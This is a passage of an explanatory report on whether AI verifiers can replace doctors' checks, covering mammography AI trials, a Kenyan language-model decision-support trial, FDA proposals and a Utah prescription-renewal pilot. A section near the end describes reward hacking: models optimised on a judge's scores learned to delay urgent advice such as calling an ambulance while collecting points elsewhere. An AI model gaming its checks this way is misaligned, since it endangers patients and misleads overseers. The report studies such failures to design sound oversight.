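The trial's main measure was interval cancers, because they include the cancers that a weaker check would have missed. The rates work out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met that goal.

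Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but led to only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have surfaced before the next screening. Some would have surfaced later, and others might never have caused harm. Of the 41 additional cancers among the first 80,000 women, 22 were in situ, meaning they had not invaded the surrounding tissue. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

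*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging the results of ScreenTrustCAD, MASAI and a Korean study, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions. In Korea a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, and the software in the study assisted that radiologist without replacing anyone.

Good results at one hospital also depend on settings that may not suit another. Dembrower and colleagues had set the threshold score at which Insight MMG would raise a flag by testing it on 6,625 older examinations from two Stockholm hospitals. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's software in the British health service. In a simulation on old mammograms, replacing the second reader with the software cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%.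 When the researchers ran the software on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold because the new images differed from the old ones.

### A language model checking clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' decisions during the visit. One clinical officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that she referred a child to a specialist with the tool's help, and that the child would otherwise have gone home. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

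Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain how the alerts work. Whenever the clinician finishes an important field in the electronic record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the medicines, the system sends the model everything entered so far. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds:

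- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, which the clinician can choose to read.
- Red means a serious safety concern. The clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can still leave the decision as it is.

At first, Penda ran the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. They also began to ignore alerts when there were too many, so Penda relaxed its standard for how complete a history had to be. For the breathless man, a useful alert would prompt the clinician to order a blood count before anyone told him he was getting blood thinners.

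Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly chosen half the clinicians in each clinic to use the tool. For the others, the model ran but showed them nothing. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, read the notes from 5,666 visits and rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits, which implies that the share of visits with such an error fell from roughly 35% to 29%. These figures are imprecise, because when two physicians judged whether the same visit contained a diagnostic error, their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was only 0.23. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

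Because the model had also run silently for the other clinicians, its final colour can be compared with the physicians' verdicts in both groups.

| Final alert | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative, but the physicians still found a diagnostic error in a fifth of the visits whose diagnosis the model had marked green. For the choice of tests, the colour had no clear relation to the error rate.

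The alerts also had little effect until clinicians acted on them. In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then fixed delays, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they ranked against colleagues. The share fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for those without it. In the first month, the reduction in diagnostic errors had been 6%, too small to distinguish from chance.

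A verifier can also give bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda used an earlier version of the system. The model gave harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and in 67 of those the harmful advice ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, by comparison, a risk in the clinician's original notes had been completely removed by the end.

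### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better when clinicians had AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Unlike in the earlier study, clinicians got no extra encouragement to follow the alerts.

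The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm, for example from a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

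The notes improved with the tool. A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 716 cases, so a lot of the good advice had little chance to help patients.

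### Why better diagnoses may not improve outcomes

One reason is that most patients in primary care recover whatever the diagnosis. About 20 in 1,000 had a treatment failure in the Kenyan trial. If wrong diagnoses caused 10 of those 20 failures, and the tool prevented 16% of those 10, in line with the earlier study, there would be 1.6 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The trial was large enough to detect a fall from 20 to 10 per 1,000. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays could take more than 100,000 patients.

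A better diagnosis also has to change the patient's care. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics, the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, or the diagnosis of malnutrition in children.

Patients' reports can also be misleading. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better after eight days, compared with 4.3% of other patients. This difference could easily be due to chance. Patients who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suspect that people were happier when they got the medicine they expected.

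But the diagnoses may not have improved as much as the notes suggest, because the physicians who judged them in Kenya had not met the patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers saw 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A doctor at the clinic examined each patient separately, provided the actual care, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

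The health workers changed their diagnoses in 41% of cases and their prescriptions in 54%. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests didn't favour the revised plans either. The model's comments led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also add tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative. The health workers did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

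When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the doctors had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. The health workers also followed only about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the doctors'.

This is a serious problem for the Kenyan results on diagnosis, because they rely on the kind of review that made the Nigerian plans look better. The Kenyan improvement may still be real, since the two tools differed and the Nigerian health workers knew that their plans would not affect anyone's care.

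### From these trials to a model checking a model

The mammography trials are good evidence that software can take over one particular kind of second reading from a human. Neither program in the Swedish trials was a language model. The software looks for signs of one disease in a standard set of images and gives a score, so a hospital can choose what score triggers a flag. Further imaging or a biopsy can usually settle a disagreement between readers. A language model checking the breathless man's diagnosis has to consider many diseases, and its objections don't come with a calibrated score.

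ScreenTrustCAD's pairing of one radiologist with the software also combined a person and a program. Two programs might share more of their errors than a person and a program would, as language models tend to, and pairing them would then help less. The software alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists (246 compared with 250), so one good automated reader may sometimes be enough, but radiologists still decided which of its flags to pursue.

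AI Consult is closer to the verifier in question because it is a language model that reads notes and comments on a diagnosis it can see. But it checked clinicians, and physicians found fault with their diagnoses in about a third of visits. If it instead checked a model that was wrong in 10% of cases, and again removed 16% of the errors, it would prevent 1.6 errors per 100 patients rather than about 5.5. It might prevent fewer if the two models made some of the same errors. Also, when AI Consult flagged a missing finding, a clinician was in the room to get it.

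The 2025 study also gives a reason not to use another model to judge whether such a check works. Physicians who rated the visits found 12.7% fewer treatment errors with the tool than without it, but GPT-4.1 found 21.5% fewer when it rated them. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model would rate highly. A first model that could revise its answer until a second one approved it might likewise learn to write answers that pass the check.

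None of these trials measured what happened to patients when one language model checked another's diagnoses. ScreenTrustCAD's design would suit such a trial. A doctor and a model could each check the same first answers blind, and a clinician could investigate every case that either flagged. Each patient would count towards both results, so the trial would need far fewer patients than one that compared separate groups. The researchers would also have to follow the patients whom neither flagged to find the errors that both missed, as Gommers and colleagues did when they counted interval cancers.

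## When an automated check can stand in for a doctor

Until someone runs a trial of one model checking another, a hospital that wants to do without a doctor's check has to rely on indirect evidence. The findings on missed errors, shared errors and follow-up suggest six conditions under which that might be reasonable:

1. Something outside the models can confirm or refute the answer.
2. Someone has measured how many dangerous errors the verifier catches, on similar patients and against a threshold set in advance.
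3. Someone has measured how often the verifier repeats the first model's errors.
4. A wrong answer does limited harm that doctors can undo.
5. Doubtful cases reach a doctor who can act on them.
6. Doctors audit a random sample of the answers that pass.

These conditions apply to a verifier whose approval lets an answer reach the patient before any doctor has read it. A verifier that only adds warnings to answers a doctor will read needs much less evidence to justify its use, because the doctor may still catch errors it misses.

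### Evidence from outside the models

Two models can agree because they learned the same mistake from the same texts. A program that multiplies a dose by a patient's weight can't make that mistake, and neither can a laboratory that counts red blood cells. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a preset rule can check dose arithmetic, so no model needs to judge it.

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) sorts verification methods into six levels by where their standard of correctness comes from. A second language model's answer is at the lowest level because the two models' errors may be correlated.

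Yin also tested a very simple outside check on a language model's diagnoses of 20 fictional cases, 10 from textbooks and 10 hard. The model got all the textbook cases right and gave acceptable answers on eight of the hard ones. In both failures, it was confident of a diagnosis even though the case included no laboratory results. Yin then wrote a rule that checks the laboratory fields and flags a confident diagnosis when the evidence for it is incomplete. After some calibration, the rule flagged only the three overconfident answers, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct.

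Three errors are too few to measure how reliably a rule catches errors. A rule that catches only 40% of such errors would still catch all three about 6% of the time, and a rule that wrongly flags 15% of good answers would also have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the other 17.

In another version, Yin used the Alvarado score, which doctors use to estimate the risk of appendicitis from eight findings. A program searches the text for the findings and, if some are missing, reports the range of scores the patient could have. For one patient the range was 3 to 8, too wide to support a diagnosis, so the program flagged the model's confident answer. For another patient the range was 7 to 9. Even a score of 7 means high risk, so the program did not flag the answer, although one blood result was missing. For the breathless man, a similar rule could hold back any prescription for a blood thinner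 until his record contains a blood count.

An outside check can confirm an answer without showing that it is complete. One of Yin's maths problems had two solutions, 0 and 2. The model gave only 2, and substituting 2 back into the problem confirmed it. Similarly, a scan might show that the man has a clot without revealing that he also has an ulcer.

The check must also get its inputs from somewhere other than the first model. Yin's program for checking maths passed all 42 of its own tests, but the language model it was checking sometimes gave it the wrong subproblem. The whole system solved between 13 and 16 of 20 problems, while the model alone solved all 20. A hospital can test for this weakness by giving the first model a wrong weight or kidney result and seeing whether the check compares that value with the record.

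### How many dangerous errors the verifier catches

The sensitivity a verifier needs depends on how often the first model makes dangerous errors. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are dangerously wrong, *s* the share of those that the verifier flags, and *f* the share of all other answers that it flags. Among the answers it passes, the share that are dangerously wrong is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

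Suppose a hospital will accept at most one dangerous error per 1,000 passed answers, and the verifier flags 5% of the other answers.

| Dangerous errors among first answers | Sensitivity needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 81% |

In Afrasyab's experiment, the model judges that checked for overconfident replies caught 29–63% of the replies the stricter clinician rejected, so none of the judges would have qualified to stand in for a doctor.

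The hospital should choose its threshold before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the verifier achieved. It should also test on patients like its own. One way is shadow deployment, which means running both models on live cases without letting anyone act on the output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists this method among those the FDA is considering.

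In their perspective, Abou Mrad and colleagues say that a report on a model judge should give its exact configuration, including the model version, instructions, rubric and settings, because small changes can have large effects. In an audit of three commercial programs that write clinical notes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. When a supplier updates the underlying model, the hospital is using a different judge, even if the product's name stays the same.

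The report should also give the number of right and wrong verdicts for each criterion, and list any criteria the developers considered and dropped. If the rubric has no criterion for whether a note preserves the advice to seek emergency care, the judge may pass notes that leave it out. The report should separate results from a random sample of cases from results on cases chosen for their high risk.

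Finally, several clinicians should apply the same rubric to the same cases without seeing the judge's verdicts or one another's. They will sometimes disagree for good reasons. When three urologists reviewed an AI auditor's flags on 124 consultations, they agreed so little on which flags were meaningful that the auditor's accuracy depended on which urologist's opinion was treated as correct.

Many studies fall well short of this. Of 49 healthcare studies in a review that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, 13 had no experts validate the judge, and the rest used a median of three. Nobody has yet tested the requirements that the perspective proposes.

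### How often both models are wrong in the same way

A verifier with high sensitivity on one set of errors may still miss the errors that the first model makes, so the hospital needs to test the two models as a pair. Clinicians who have seen neither model's answers establish the correct diagnoses. The hospital then counts the cases in which both models were wrong, and how many of those had the same wrong answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues ask for the same kind of count for panels of judges, along with each judge's model family.

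The test cases should include real patients with incomplete notes, since missing information is one of the main reasons why two models fail together.

Choosing a very different second model may not be enough. By the earlier formula for shared errors, two models that are each wrong in 10% of cases would give the same wrong diagnosis to about three patients in 1,000, even if their errors were unrelated. If all those errors are dangerous, the pair exceeds a limit of one in 1,000. The hospital then needs a better first model or evidence from outside the models.

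### Limited and reversible harm

If one in 1,000 answers that pass the check is wrong, a million passed answers will include about 1,000 errors. A hospital might accept that rate if the error is prescribing a useless skin cream, but it probably shouldn't if the error is prescribing a blood thinner to someone with a bleeding ulcer.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper ranks the functions of AI devices along two axes. The first is what the software does, and *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four steps on this axis: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The second is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

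Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's commentary, gives some of the FDA's examples of how risk varies. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department carries a lot, even though it is only advice. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make that advice less directive. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection without a doctor is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, because patients are less able to judge whether an answer is reliable. If no doctor checks the answer, the patient has to make that judgment.

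Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026), in *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, are stricter. They sort uses of language models in intensive care into three tiers by how much harm an error could do, whether doctors could reverse it, and how much clinical judgement the task needs. They put drug dosing, triage and diagnosis without a clinician in the highest tier, and advise against these uses outside research and controlled pilots. They arrived at the tiers by discussion and have not tested them.

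They also put a task in the same tier regardless of how well the model performs. That is sensible for deciding how much evidence to demand, but a task with severe consequences can still be safe to automate if errors are rare enough and an independent check catches most of them.

To test this condition, clinicians can write down the worst plausible result of an error for each kind of answer, how soon someone would notice it, and what anyone could still do by then. For example, a wrong blood thinner might cause a fatal haemorrhage, and staff might not notice the error for a few hours, when treatment may not always be enough to save the patient.

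### Getting doubtful cases to a doctor

A flag helps only if it leads to a better decision, so the doctor who receives it needs time, access to the patient and the authority to stop the treatment. A hospital can test this by sending known difficult cases through the system and recording how long each case waits and what the doctor changes. It also has to limit flags to a number its doctors can handle.

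The largest published example of such routing comes from mental health. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that clients of the American company Grow Therapy use between therapy sessions. The coach held 352,649 conversations over ten months, far too many for clinicians to read. The company oversees it in three layers.

The first layer is the coach's design. Its instructions are not to diagnose, recommend medicines or handle crises, and to send clients back to their therapist for these. Before releasing a new version, the company tests it in simulated conversations that clinical psychologists devised. In one, a client who asks for help with anxiety gradually reveals that they are taking more than the prescribed dose of a medicine. A separate model scores the results, and the company compares samples of its scores with human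 ratings.

In the second layer, another model reads each message while the coach prepares its reply. If it finds signs of serious danger, such as active suicidal thoughts, the system pauses the conversation, shows crisis contacts and alerts the therapist, who decides whether the client may use the coach again.

In the third layer, a model scores every transcript after the conversation ends, and clinicians read some of them. They give priority to safety events and sample low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

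In this review, the clinicians found that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted its thresholds. They also noticed that the coach tended to side with clients in their quarrels with other people. The company traced this partly to how much earlier conversation the coach was given, and reduced that amount.

Clinicians confirmed problems in flagged conversations about four times as often as in unflagged ones. The flags are therefore useful for deciding what to read, but this ratio alone doesn't show how many problems they miss. If the model flags a share *x* of conversations, the flagged ones contain about 4*x*/(1 + 3*x*) of all the problems. If it flags 10%, they contain about 31%, so clinicians who read only those conversations would miss about 69% of the problems. Scult and colleagues, all of whom work for or with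 the company, do not report an overall miss rate.

### Random audits and what they can prove

Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that sending doubtful cases to clinicians can't replace random review, because a model acting as judge can't refer failures it doesn't detect. If disagreement between two models triggers the review, clinicians should also read a random sample of cases where the models agreed.

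If doctors review *n* randomly chosen answers that passed the check and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate among passed answers is about 3/*n*. If a share *r* of the passed answers is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones contain no error is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. That chance equals 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Passed answers reviewed, with no errors found | What the audit supports | Doctors' time at five minutes each |
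|---|---|---|
| 300 | An error rate below 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | An error rate below 0.1% | 250 hours |

The number of answers that doctors review matters far more than the percentage they review. If they find no errors in 300 answers, the upper bound on the error rate is about the same whether the hospital has passed 10,000 answers or a million. If they find one error among the 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

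The bound assumes that the doctors recognise every error they read. If they recognise only 70%, an audit of 300 answers that finds no errors supports an error rate below 1.4%. They will recognise fewer if they know that the verifier approved the answer, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend hiding its verdict. Doctors who reread the same thin notes will also miss whatever the notes leave out. An audit of diagnoses should therefore check what happened to the patients, for example by phoning them two weeks later, as the researchers did in the Kenyan trial.

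The same arithmetic means doctors must read many answers to prove high sensitivity before launch. To show that it catches 98% of dangerous errors, a verifier has to catch about 150 without a miss. If 5% of first answers are dangerously wrong, doctors must read about 3,000 answers to find that many. If a better first model is dangerously wrong in only 0.5% of answers, catching about 15 without a miss is enough to show that equally few errors get through, but doctors still have to read about 3,000 answers to find those 15. Planting errors saves time, though planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

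An audit describes the system only as it was at the time. To detect later changes, Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest rescoring a fixed set of labelled cases, which shows whether the judge has changed, and having clinicians review new cases, which shows whether it still suits the current patients. They also propose keeping a running total of how far disagreements between clinicians and the judge exceed the expected number, and investigating when the total reaches a preset level. If the hospital then switches the verifier off, it needs an already tested fallback, because even a faulty verifier may have been blocking some dangerous answers.

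### Systems that learn to pass the check

A verifier that meets all six conditions can still become less useful once developers use its scores to improve the first model. Suppose version A of a diagnostic model makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and the verifier detects 15 of them. Version B makes 30, but the verifier detects only five, perhaps because B writes more confidently and doesn't mention missing tests. A team that keeps the version with fewer detected errors will choose B. Training a model directly on the verifier's scores can have the same effect, and it gives the model many more chances to produce answers that the verifier wrongly accepts.

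Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of medical consultations in which this seems to have happened. The training reward added up points for separate items, so a model could delay the crucial instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Judged by physicians' criteria that were not used in training, the trained model's answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's.

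An automated check can also make a change of instructions look better than it is. Afrasyab tested a prompt intended to make models more careful when information was missing. The prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when one model judged the answers, but by 13.1 points when a model from another family did. It also lowered the rate of correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model tested. A team that looked only at the first judge's safety score would have missed most of this loss in accuracy.

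Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want developers to compare the new version with the old one on sealed cases that played no part in its development. The assessors should be independent of the judge and not know which version wrote which answer. Once the results guide further revisions, those cases are no longer an independent test. For high-risk uses, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend treating models trained on a judge's scores as experimental until a study in real use supports them.

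A similar problem can arise within a single case if the first model is allowed to revise its answer until the verifier accepts it. Suppose the verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers and the model submits three different wrong answers in turn. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Sending the case to a doctor after the first rejection avoids this.

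### What the FDA has proposed and cleared

The FDA's discussion paper touches on several of these conditions but requires none of them. It says the experts who grade a device's answers should be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. According to Innolitics, which quotes the paper, this "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Independence removes some conflicts of interest, but models from unrelated companies can still make the same mistakes, so a hospital would also have to measure shared errors.

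The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeated benchmark tests and independent clinicians' reviews of samples. In Question 20, it asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do part of this monitoring. A language model used this way needs the same evidence as any other verifier, including audits by people. Innolitics favours this approach and has been asking the FDA to accept LLM judges since 2024; it also builds them for clients. Lenz observes that the FDA has previously said it could accept such an approach but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

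None of this is binding. The FDA's own page says that the paper does not set out what evidence the agency will expect from manufacturers, or settle whether the agency has the legal authority for these approaches. The comment period ended on October 19, 2026, and Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. Covington also notes that the paper doesn't specify how much scrutiny each combination of activity and consequence would bring.

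The FDA has cleared one product that uses a language model within narrow limits, an app called UpDoc that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) reports that the FDA posted the clearance in December 2025 and the company announced it in June 2026. Hospital groups including the Cleveland Clinic are piloting the app, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026).

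Patients talk or type to the app, which records their blood sugar, meals, insulin use and symptoms. The language model handles the conversation, but a fixed program calculates the dose, as the law firm Steptoe explains. The patient's doctor has already chosen the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. If a patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention, according to an FDA summary (2025).

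This design meets several of the conditions. Anyone can recompute the dose, the maximum dose limits the harm, and unexpected cases go to a person. The conversation may be a weak point. If the app records a blood sugar of 80 as 180, the dose will be wrong even though the program calculates it correctly from the number it was given. A glucose meter that sends its readings straight to the app avoids that risk.

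The FDA based its clearance of UpDoc on the app's similarity to an older dose calculator, along with software documentation and tests of whether people could use it safely. In the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the entry for clinical studies is "not applicable", so the clearance is not evidence that patients do better with UpDoc. The company may make certain changes without a new application, but only if the dosing program stays deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.

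### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone further by letting an AI system from the company Doctronic make a decision that normally needs a clinician. The system renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, changes to treatment, and controlled or addictive drugs. An error therefore usually means continuing a treatment that a clinician once chose, which can still do harm if, for instance, the patient's kidneys have since got worse.

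According to Healthesystems, the contract has three phases. A physician reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. In the last phase, review drops to a random sample, which *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, puts at about 10% of prescriptions. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a physician in all three phases.

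According to Healthesystems' description of the contract, the initial review covers 250 patients in total, but Fortune (2026) and Dinsmore report that it covers 250 renewals for each category of drug. If the reviewers found no errors in 250 renewals of one category, the error rate for that category would probably be below 1.2%. But 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is little more than one per drug, which is too few to reveal a problem with any particular drug.

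The pilot began in January 2026. It was still in its first phase, in which physicians review the system's decisions, according to the latest account, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, according to results published in May, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, 250 cases would produce about 180 recommended renewals and 16 disagreements. Utah needs to know how many of the disagreements concerned dangerous errors before the system sends renewals to pharmacies without prior review. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review.

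The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also examines whether the system should have to consult the patient's existing health record, which would let it compare what patients report with their earlier diagnoses and test results. The clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah say the pilot took them by surprise, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026).

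### A dose calculation and a case of chest pain

Suppose doctors have decided to treat the breathless man for a clot, and a model has to calculate the dose for an injection of a blood thinner at 1 mg per kilogram. He weighs 80 kg, so the dose is 80 mg. Now suppose a 55-year-old woman writes to a clinic's chat service about chest pain that began this morning, and a model replies that she has probably strained a muscle. Nobody has asked whether the pain spreads to her arm, and she hasn't had an electrocardiogram or a blood test for heart damage.

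| Condition | Dose calculation | Chest pain, incomplete history |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence | A program can recompute the dose | None until someone examines or tests her |
| Dangerous errors caught | Nearly all planted errors, with the best models | Unknown, and model judges often miss overconfidence |
| Shared errors | Mainly wrong inputs | Likely, since both models lack the same facts |
| Harm | Severe, but a maximum dose limits it | Severe and possibly irreversible |
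| Doubtful cases | A mismatch goes to a pharmacist | Almost every case is doubtful |
| Random audit | Quick, and a program can check every dose | Needs follow-up of the patients |

An automated check can replace the person who would otherwise repeat the man's dose calculation, provided that it takes his weight from a reliable source. If a nurse recorded his weight in pounds, about 176, the program would approve a dose of 176 mg. Comparing the entry with earlier weights and refusing doses above a fixed maximum would catch many such mistakes. Devanand and colleagues would still want a clinician involved because of the possible harm. A clinician should be involved, but to decide whether the man should get the drug at all, which the arithmetic can't determine. Even a correctly calculated dose could kill him if he has a bleeding ulcer.

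The woman's case meets almost none of the conditions, so a second model's approval shouldn't be enough to send her the reassuring answer. An automated check can still help by holding that answer back. A rule like Yin's could block any harmless explanation for chest pain until the record contains the missing history and test results, and the clinic could tell her to get urgent care in the meantime. This rule would raise many false alarms, and the FDA's discussion paper treats unnecessary escalation as a safety problem too, so the clinic would have to count false alarms as well as missed heart attacks.

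Her test results would provide the missing outside evidence, and an automated check of the complete record might eventually stand in for a doctor. The clinic would first have to show that the check rarely clears patients who are having a heart attack. To support a claim that this happens in fewer than one in 1,000 cleared patients, the clinic would need to follow up about 3,000 of them and find no heart attacks.
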